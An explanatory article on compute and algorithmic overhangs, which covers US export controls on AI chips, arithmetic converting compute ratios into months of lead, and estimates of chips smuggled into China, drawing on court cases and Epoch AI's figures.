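# Compute and algorithmic overhangs: how hidden AI capacity can suddenly change a rival's position

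## What an overhang is and how it can mislead a rival

In artificial intelligence (AI), an overhang is capacity that a developer or state already has and could quickly turn into AI capability, but has not yet done so. Examples include idle computer chips and a better training method that would get more out of the same chips. Suppose a state believes its laboratories are a year ahead of a rival's, then learns that the rival has twice as many chips as the state had counted. Neither side's models have changed, but the rival can probably build a stronger model sooner than the state had planned for.

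Most of the evidence on overhangs concerns the United States and China, because analysts have counted chips and compared models more closely there than anywhere else. The mechanisms would work the same way between any two rivals, including companies.

### Chips, training and the frontier

Large AI models run on specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, such as the H100. A newer chip may do several times the work of an older one, so analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

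Developers use AI chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it that help determine its output, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, and each user's question and each additional copy of the model takes more computation. Most AI chips can do both, though not equally well. Training spreads one job over thousands of chips and so needs fast links between them, while inference depends more on memory. A company that serves millions of customers could therefore divert some of its chips to training, and one that has just finished a large training run could use its chips to run many copies of the new model.

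The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given time. People usually measure a lead in months, by how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. Some developers publish their models as open weights, which anyone may download, run and test, while others keep the weights private and sell access. Either way, the public sees only what the developer chose to release.

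### Where the term comes from

The word "overhang" entered AI discussion through forecasts about machines of human-level intelligence. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong with revisions going back to October 2012, defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. It cites *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. The entry notes that AI projects of the time used supercomputers for brute force. Chess programs searched deeper, and IBM's Watson ran many parallel operations over large databases to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The entry argues that this was probably not the best use of the hardware. It also argues that the human brain is a poor guide to how much computation intelligence requires, because evolution produced it without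 a plan and a deliberate design might manage with much less.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on how fast AI might move from human level to far beyond it. He argued that the speed depends on how much effort goes into improving the system and on its "recalcitrance", meaning how little it improves for a given effort. A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance. If the first human-level program needs few chips and many more are available, its owners can improve it by adding more. He made a similar point about content, arguing that a machine that reads very fast could quickly learn a great deal from the internet.

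*Hardware overhang*, a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, gives the clearest definition of an overhang. There is a hardware overhang if enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody writes the software. Many copies of the first such system would then probably be running almost at once. If the software instead comes while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

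An early objection to Bostrom's use of the idea appears in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's guide to his chapter. One participant asked why the spare resources would still be unused when AI reached human level. Extra hardware also helps weak systems and can partly make up for poor software, so developers should have used it before then. Another participant replied that the right algorithm might be so unlike its predecessors that it fails completely until the day it works, but conceded that the algorithm's sudden success would then need an explanation that the overhang doesn't provide.

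The objection is a good one against a jump that surprises everyone, including the developer. But a jump can surprise a rival without surprising the developer. A company can know about every chip it owns and use them all sensibly while a foreign government has counted only half of them. Part of the objection still applies between rivals, because chips are expensive and lose value as better ones arrive, so a developer in a race has a strong reason to use them. Anyone who claims that a rival holds a large idle stock should be able to explain why it is idle.

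### One phrase with several meanings

"Compute overhang" has since spread well beyond these authors and no longer has an agreed definition. Researchers have complained that readers will misunderstand anyone who uses it without saying what it means. At least four senses are in circulation:

- The world already has enough hardware for human-level AI.
- Once a powerful system exists, the available hardware will run many copies of it (the AI Impacts sense).
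- Developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger than they are now.
- Better algorithms would draw far more capability from the same hardware, whether people find those algorithms soon or AI systems find them later.

The claim that the world already has enough hardware is the weakest of these. With arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough, so the claim is meaningless unless its defenders specify the methods. They answer that we can still ask how likely it is that a few easily found insights would bring human-level AI within an ordinary budget. That is a reasonable question, but it is about algorithms. For a forecast about one rival, the world's chip supply matters less than how many chips that rival uses and how many it could use.

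When comparing rivals, it is best to assess hardware and methods separately, because different evidence bears on each. From here on, a compute overhang means chips that a developer could soon use for much larger training runs, or to run many more copies of a model, than at present. Whether a deliberate pause in training builds up such an overhang is a separate dispute. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computation yields relative to a reference method. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

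### What outsiders see and what they miss

A government or research institute has to judge a rival's progress in AI from sales figures, customs records, satellite photographs of data centres, scientific papers, and the performance of released models. These sources can miss capacity in the rival's hardware, methods, and unreleased models.

An observer can see a rival's recorded chip shipments, large buildings and power supply, but not chips that are smuggled in, rented in another country, stored in a warehouse or scattered over many small sites. The effect of finding such chips on the observer's forecast depends on whether the rival has been using them. If the rival has been training on them all along, its released models already reflect them. The observer had credited better methods for results that came from more hardware, so a corrected count lowers the estimate of the rival's methods without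 much changing the forecast for its next model. Unused chips have not contributed to any model yet, so finding them is a reason to expect faster progress. Finding chips that the rival uses for other work but could divert to training is also a reason to expect faster progress.

Methods leave fewer traces than hardware. Outsiders can read what a laboratory publishes, see what it charges for its models, and compare a model's quality with the computation its developer reports. They cannot see the techniques a company keeps secret, or whether an impressive result took one attempt or fifty. Nobody can see the algorithmic overhang that exists when a much better method is possible but undiscovered. The owner of the chips knows no more about that method than the rival does, so spying cannot reveal it. How far its discovery would shift the lead depends on who finds it and how long they keep it secret.

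An unreleased model is an overhang only in a slightly loose sense, since its developer has already turned the capacity into capability, but it misleads outsiders just as badly. A laboratory normally tests a model internally before releasing it, and may never release it. Public models therefore show only the minimum a laboratory can do, and the gap between that minimum and its actual capability can differ from one laboratory to the next. Two rivals whose public models are equally capable may be months apart. In that case the estimated lead is already wrong when the estimate is made, whereas idle chips only make a lead likely to shrink later.

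An observer can also overestimate a rival's capacity. Once people know that a rival may be hiding something, they may count chips that lack enough electricity or the fast links needed for a large training run, or a rumoured model that turned out badly. An overestimate may cause as much trouble as an underestimate because of how governments might respond. A strategic window is a period in which a state believes that acting now is much better than acting later. Because the belief alone creates the window, a revised count of a rival's chips can suddenly open one even if the rival has done nothing new. The state may then consider preventive action, meaning sabotage, attack or coercion to stop the rival from growing stronger.

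### US controls on chips since October 2022

Much of the uncertainty about Chinese hardware comes from American law. Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences for advanced chips. The controls mostly applied to named Chinese firms, such as Huawei, under the first Trump administration, and were extended to whole classes of chips from 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists the steps up to September 2025. Information on later steps comes from official notices, law firms and the press.

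- On 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS released its first broad rule on advanced computing chips and the machines for making them. The rule caught Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.
- In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by also looking at a chip's total processing performance and its performance density. Nvidia responded in November with three more chips for China. One of them, the H20, has fewer processing cores than the H100 but strong memory, which suits it to inference.
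- In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and added 140 organisations to the list of those that need a licence.
- In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant partly to stop China from reaching chips through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.
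- In spring 2025 BIS began to require a licence for the H20 too. By August it had approved sales again, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.
- On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, in return for a 25 percent payment to the United States, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) records. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) ranks the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gave effect to the change in January: for certain chips BIS would no longer presume that it should refuse a licence, and would decide case by case.
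- On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access, the use of chips over a network while they stand in another country.

The November 2026 rule goes furthest beyond the original idea of stopping chips at the border. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that many US lawmakers and policymakers complained that cloud computing let China rent processing power built on American technology. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their use changes. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments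 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now also need a licence, with some exceptions, and that the rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule. Both legal analyses say the rule takes effect on 19 November, while ETV Bharat says it takes effect immediately.

This history makes China's chips hard to count in two ways. The legal stock includes chips that companies bought before a ban, chips that Nvidia weakened to stay under a threshold, and chips that Washington banned and later allowed, so the total number means little until the chips are converted to a common unit. The controls also give buyers a motive to hide chips they obtain by other routes, which ordinary sales figures will then miss. The remote-access rule may slightly offset this secrecy. The National Law Review notes that BIS expects sellers to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres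 make on their customers, including who owns those customers. It adds that if a data centre will not supply the information, the seller must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.

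## How chips and algorithms combine into a lead in months

To turn chip counts into an estimate of how many months a rival is behind, a government first works out how much effective compute each side can put into a model. It then estimates how long the leader took to grow from the follower's level to its own. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the uncertainty is in the inputs.

### Effective compute

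Effective compute is the product of four quantities:

$$E = \text{chips} \times \text{share} \times \text{time} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

- Chips means the developer's stock in H100-equivalents (H100e).
- Share is the fraction of that stock that works on the project in question, for instance one training run.
- Time is how long those chips work on it, in months.
- Algorithmic efficiency is a plain number. A value of 2 means that the developer's method needs half as much computation as the reference method to reach the same capability.

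The unit of effective compute is therefore the H100e-month, the work of one H100-equivalent running for one month with the reference method.

Suppose a company has 200,000 H100e, gives half of them to a training run for three months, and uses a method twice as efficient as the reference. Its effective compute is 200,000 × 0.5 × 3 × 2, or 600,000 H100e-months. A rival with only 50,000 H100e could match that by giving the run 80 percent of its chips for six months with a method 2.5 times as efficient as the reference (50,000 × 0.8 × 6 × 2.5). The rival's model would surprise an observer who had only counted chips. But if both companies start on the same day, the rival finishes three months later.

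### From a ratio to a number of months

The second step requires *g*, the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so *g* is the product of their annual growth factors. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, *g* is 15.

A lead in months measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of open-weight models, calls this the backward-looking question. The forward-looking question is when the follower will reach the leader's present level, which nobody can observe yet.

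Going back *t* years divides the leader's effective compute by *g* multiplied by itself *t* times. The lag is the value of *t* at which the result equals the follower's effective compute today:

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln(E_\text{leader} / E_\text{follower})}{\ln(g)}$$

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and multiplying by 12 converts the result to months. The formula assumes that equal effective compute produces equal capability, whoever owns it. The same formula, with the follower's growth rate in place of the leader's, gives the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. That time equals the lag if both sides grow equally fast and is longer if the follower grows more slowly.

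Only the ratio between the two sides matters, because AI developers advance by multiplying their resources. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, likewise argues that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute. The effect of discovering hidden chips therefore depends on how many the rival was already known to have. If a rival had 100,000 H100e and an observer finds another 100,000, the rival's stock doubles, which is worth about three months when *g* is 15. If the rival already had a million, the same find is worth less than two weeks.

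### A worked example

In late 2026 the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours said the US had roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. ChinaTalk traces the ratio to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and says it compares only the compute available to the top US and Chinese laboratories, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

If both sides give the same share of their chips to their main project, train for the same time and use equally good methods, the ratio of effective compute is also 16. With *g* at 15, the lag is ln(16) / ln(15) = 2.77 / 2.71 = 1.02 years, or about 12 months. These values are illustrative, and the resulting lag is longer than the average of seven months by which Chinese models have trailed since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

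If the follower has twice as many chips as anyone had counted and puts them to work, the ratio falls from 16 to 8 and the lag from 12 months to 9. A second doubling cuts the lag to 6 months. Each doubling removes ln(2) / ln(15) of a year, or about 3 months. Four doublings would close the gap, since 16 is 2⁴.

A method that made the follower's chips ten times as productive would cut its lag by ln(10) / ln(15) of a year, or about 10 months, leaving about 2 months. Once the leader also has the method, the ratio returns to 16 and the lead to 12 months.

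All these reductions apply only to capacity that the follower's released models do not already reflect.

Published estimates follow roughly the same arithmetic. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress looked at how capability has grown with compute and concluded that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, which implies a *g* of about 13. The think tank also estimated that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, closes about half the gap. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The formula gives the same figure, because halving the lag means taking the square root of the 16-fold ratio. Each doubling of chips is therefore worth a little over 3 months.

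Other writers estimate a longer lead from the same compute advantage. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) treats a tenfold compute advantage as worth roughly one to two years. The formula gives one year if *g* is 10 and two years if *g* is about 3.2. A *g* of 3.2 could account for the recent rate of growth in hardware or in algorithms, but hardly for both.

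### How fast compute is growing

The value of a doubling depends on *g*, so the growth rates need checking. The fivefold figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010 for the most notable AI models of all kinds.

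Newer evidence points to the lower part of that interval. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI's stock grew roughly fourfold a year, from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It derived those figures from the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed. It also cautions that it has little data on closed models' training runs after early 2025, so the fivefold rate may describe the recent past better than the present.

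The threefold rate for algorithms is also a round number. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Epoch, cited in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025), found that from 2012 to 2023 the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved every eight to nine months. That means algorithms became 2.5 to 2.8 times more efficient each year, though other researchers dispute the rate.

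The supply of new chips is growing more slowly than the leading laboratories' use of them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock has grown faster, at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If sales keep growing at 2.5 times a year, growth in the stock must eventually slow to the same rate.

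World chip sales matter to a leading laboratory because its compute can grow faster than the world's only if its share rises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would hold about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than the industry. That limit is still some way off, and Epoch AI expected the two companies' compute to roughly quadruple again in 2026.

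A *g* of 7.5, from compute growing 2.5 times and algorithms 3 times, is therefore a reasonable slow case for the next few years. For the recent past, 12 may fit better than 15. The last three columns of the table below are in months.

| Compute growth per year | Algorithm growth per year | *g* | Lag for a 16-fold gap | Removed by one doubling | Removed by a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
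| 5× | 3× | 15 | 12.3 | 3.1 | 10.2 |
| 4× | 3× | 12 | 13.4 | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 13.7 |

The faster the leader's effective compute grows, the fewer months of lead a given hardware gap provides. A leader whose effective compute grows 15-fold every year had a sixteenth of its present amount about a year ago, while one whose compute doubles every year had that amount four years ago. A slowdown in chip sales would therefore lengthen the US lead in months even if the ratio of chips stayed at 16. Uncounted Chinese chips would then also remove more months, but doubling China's total would still remove a quarter of the lead that a 16-fold gap provides.

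The same arithmetic applies to a leader that loses compute. A US laboratory that gave up half its chips would lose 3 or 4 months of its lead. ChinaTalk uses this reasoning to argue that the United States would lose less ground by slowing down than people expect.

### What the formula leaves out

Even if each tenfold increase in effective compute improves capability less than the last, the lag stays the same, because the follower still matches what the leader could do with the same effective compute. The formula is less accurate when gains in its four terms don't fully multiply. A developer that doubles the chips on a training run without finding more good data may get less than a doubling's worth of progress, and an efficiency gain measured on small models may shrink on large ones. The estimate of three months per doubling is therefore more reliable for one doubling than for four at once.

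**National totals.** A national chip count can mislead without an estimate of the share that goes to one project, because countries do not train models themselves. The chip-import data listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* show that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That ratio of about 7 corresponds to a lead of just under 9 months when *g* is 15, compared with 12 months for the 16-fold ratio between laboratories.

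Even within one country, how a company concentrates its chips can matter more than how many it owns. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI still could not tell whether Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind, had more compute than OpenAI, which had 1.7 million. Much of Google's hardware served cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems.

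An older scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, applies the same idea to China. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 percent of the advanced chips suitable for AI and China had 15 percent, a ratio of 5. It then imagined China moving chips worth 10 percent of the world's compute into one national project, while the largest American project had 15 to 20 percent. The ratio between the two projects would be 1.5 to 2. With *g* at 15, the lag would fall from 7 months to 2 or 3 without China acquiring any more chips.

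The largest single site is another possible measure, since a training run needs fast links between its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a comparison of sites can go out of date within months.

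The formula has no separate term for data or talent. ChinaTalk points out that laboratories pay a premium for the newest datasets and training environments, which often sell for much less some months later. A follower willing to wait can spend the savings elsewhere, and those savings will not show up in a chip count.

In the formula, skilled researchers count toward algorithmic efficiency, but they need chips to test their ideas, so the four terms are less independent than they appear. The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI systems multiplied the pool of top researchers by 1,000 while compute stayed constant, and found that progress sped up only 25-fold. It concluded that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would not outweigh the American advantage in chips.

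Laboratories also learn from each other's ideas. Epoch AI recounts that after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months, some using several times less training compute. But it doubts that such spillovers are large enough to make up for a big shortage of compute. If a follower benefits from them, its algorithmic efficiency is higher than its own research would explain, and an estimate based on chips alone will overstate its lag.

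A country that catches up in training may still have too few chips to use its model as widely as the leader can. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compares compute to factory equipment because a firm with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but not many. Heim, then leading compute research at the think tank RAND, argued in 2025 that export controls affect a whole economy's use of AI more than any single training run. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's chips might build an equally good model a year later, but it could run only about a sixteenth as many copies as the leader could on its current chips. If the aim is to automate research or cyber operations, the number of copies may matter as much as when the first one is built.

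H100-equivalents are also a poor unit for estimating how many copies of a model can run, because they usually reflect a chip's peak arithmetic speed and not its memory or its links to other chips. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Two stocks of chips with the same total in H100-equivalents can therefore run very different numbers of copies.

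## Smuggled chips and the attempts to count them

Chips smuggled into China in violation of American law do not appear in records of sales to China. The seller records a customer in Malaysia or Thailand, and the Chinese buyer has no reason to correct the record. Researchers have to infer the number of smuggled chips from court cases, black-market dealers and customs data. Their estimates range from about 450,000 to roughly two million H100e. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is mostly legal.

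### How a restricted chip reaches China

Shipping restricted chips to China requires a licence, so smugglers need a buyer somewhere else. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes two likely kinds of buyer. Small shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to China, sometimes labelled as tea or toys. Cloud companies that act as fronts order much larger volumes directly from server makers and re-export some of them.

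The best-documented large case concerns Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the alleged scheme ran as follows:

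1. Liaw and Chang had executives of a company in Southeast Asia order servers in that company's name. False records showed the company as the final user, so that Super Micro would approve the orders.
2. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to the buyer.
3. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, where third-party brokers had customers waiting.
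4. For audits, the defendants filled a rented warehouse with dummy servers, non-working replicas of which they had thousands. Before a US government inspection, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Surveillance cameras filmed them.

Prosecutors say that the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. They say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but give no figure for other periods. It is hard to see where else the rest could have gone. Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS estimate, points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Press reports place the buyer in Bangkok, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

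*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 and that Liaw denies the charges. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* adds that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027 and that Chang has yet to appear. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, said in August after an independent review that its current senior managers had not known of the alleged scheme.

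Once the servers are in China, they are easy to sell because Chinese law does not forbid trade in chips that the United States restricts. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for such chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The server listings that gave a stock figure averaged around 1,200 chips each. The chips may be resold several times between the smuggler and the final user. According to Chinese financing filings cited by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belong to a drone distributor, whose supplier was an offshoot of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

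Newer cases follow much the same pattern. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Prosecutors in Taiwan accuse nine people of arranging the export of 130 servers that were supposedly bound for Japan, 74 of which reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that the authorities discovered the operation during a drug investigation. Both cases are still before the courts.

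### The Megaspeed chips

It is disputed whether any chips are missing from Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Megaspeed buys Nvidia servers, installs them in Southeast Asian data centres and rents them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Grunewald, drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, writes that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000.

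Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it has not said how many it found there. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

The official investigations have not settled the matter either. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) confirmed on 17 November that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but announced no charges. It also disclosed that Nvidia had put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a *New York Times* report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments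 of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given permission. Singapore is also investigating. Malaysia's trade ministry denied in November that it had cleared the company, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

Chips that an auditor cannot find may be in China, or in a warehouse in Malaysia waiting for a data centre with enough power. An estimate of China's domestic stock changes by 50,000 chips depending on which is true, and most of those chips are from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

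### Epoch AI's estimate, step by step

The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by Isabel Juniewicz. She separately counted chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and chips being sold on the Chinese market. Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the counts should roughly agree.

Juniewicz first listed the diversion cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had made public, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, counts as about 2.5 H100s. Two of the twelve cases, Super Micro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000), make up almost nine-tenths of the total.

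Some of the allegations may be false, and some diverted chips may never have arrived. Juniewicz therefore assumed that reports were about 80 percent accurate overall, then adjusted individual cases. For the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers, she used a range of half to all reaching China, because prosecutors wrote that most of them had gone there. For Megaspeed, she allowed for the possibility that no chips reached China.

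**Detection.** Most smuggling probably never becomes a public case, so the known total has to be scaled up:

$$\text{total smuggled} = \frac{\text{H100e in known cases that really arrived}}{\text{detection rate}}$$

Nobody knows the detection rate for chip smuggling. Juniewicz estimated a median of 25 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion (about 25 percent detected) and corporate fraud (33 percent). She expects detection to be better than in some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments.

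This side of the estimate gives a median of 530,000 H100e. At a detection rate of 25 percent, that implies that about 130,000 of the 282,000 H100e in the known cases really arrived. Dividing both numbers by different detection rates shows how much depends on the guess:

| Detection rate | Total if all 282,000 arrived | Total if 130,000 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 520,000 |
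| 60% | 470,000 | 220,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 160,000 |

Uncertainty about the known cases changes the estimate by a factor of two, while uncertainty about the detection rate changes it by a factor of eight. Epoch AI's interval for this side, 180,000 to 1.6 million, is close to the range in the right-hand column. A note in the same report puts the upper end of the detection rate at 60 percent instead of 80, which would raise the bottom of the range but not change the top.

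The weakness of this division is the size of the undetected flow it implies. At 25 percent detection, about 400,000 H100e must have reached China unnoticed, equal to nearly three more schemes the size of Super Micro's. Large schemes are probably easier to catch than small ones. If the undetected chips came through small operations, there must be a great many of them, and someone inside China could check whether they exist.

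Juniewicz also estimated smuggling from dealers' sales, adapting a CNAS method. She multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then divided by the share of smuggled chips that passes through dealers. For 2024 she assumed 38 to 150 dealers, based on reporters who had found 70 to 100 sellers, and about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer. She put the share that passes through dealers at about 82 percent, since some users arrange their own imports.

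Using the geometric mean of each range gives about 75 dealers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Dividing by 0.82 gives about 146,000. Epoch AI's final figure for 2024 is 169,000.

Fewer reporters counted dealers in 2025, so Juniewicz widened her range for that year to between 20 and 200 dealers. She also allowed for much bigger dealers from April to July, when the US government was blocking H20 sales to China and Chinese buyers turned to the black market. The *Financial Times* had reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. Over both years, the dealer method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

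Both counts are Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a range of results. Juniewicz averaged the draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion count because it is based on indictments with specific quantities. The combined estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

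The combined interval is narrower than either of the two it came from. Averaging narrows the interval when the errors in the two estimates are independent, but these errors are only partly independent. Five cases appear on both lists, and Epoch AI cannot tell how many of the chips that the *Financial Times* found on the Chinese market came from the Super Micro scheme. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

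Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories. Adding the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100e makes the smuggled share about a third of the total. The share would be a fifth at the low end of the estimate's interval and more than half at the high end.

### How other estimates compare

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added 312,000 H100e for 2025, for a total of 452,000 and a 90% interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's total is higher because it assumes more chips in 2025 (280,000 against ChinaTalk's 216,000) and a larger share of Blackwells among them. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 2024 chips as a full H100, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s.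 Epoch AI converts the same chips to 103,000 H100e, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

The three estimates roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's number and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's dealer model. New cases can also change the estimates substantially. The Super Micro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's simulated estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. However, a new case doesn't always mean that more chips were smuggled, since it may only reveal more of the same total.

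A report by the news site The Information, summarised by Outlook India, alleges that a network of companies in China and Singapore moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify the claim, and the network may overlap with Megaspeed. If the report is right and there is no overlap, the known cases would come to about 520,000 H100e. In that case, either the total smuggled is well above 660,000 H100e, or investigators have found far more than a quarter of it.

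Researchers who rely only on official documents find very few chips. C4ADS, an American nonprofit, searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found 56 chips worth $1.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS (2026) says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

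Customs statistics offer a way to check for smuggling that doesn't depend on court cases or dealers. When one country exports to another, both record the shipment, and the two records should roughly match. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

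A seizure at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026 shows how such a gap could arise. Customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips that the shipper had declared as electronic components (The Straits Times, *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*).

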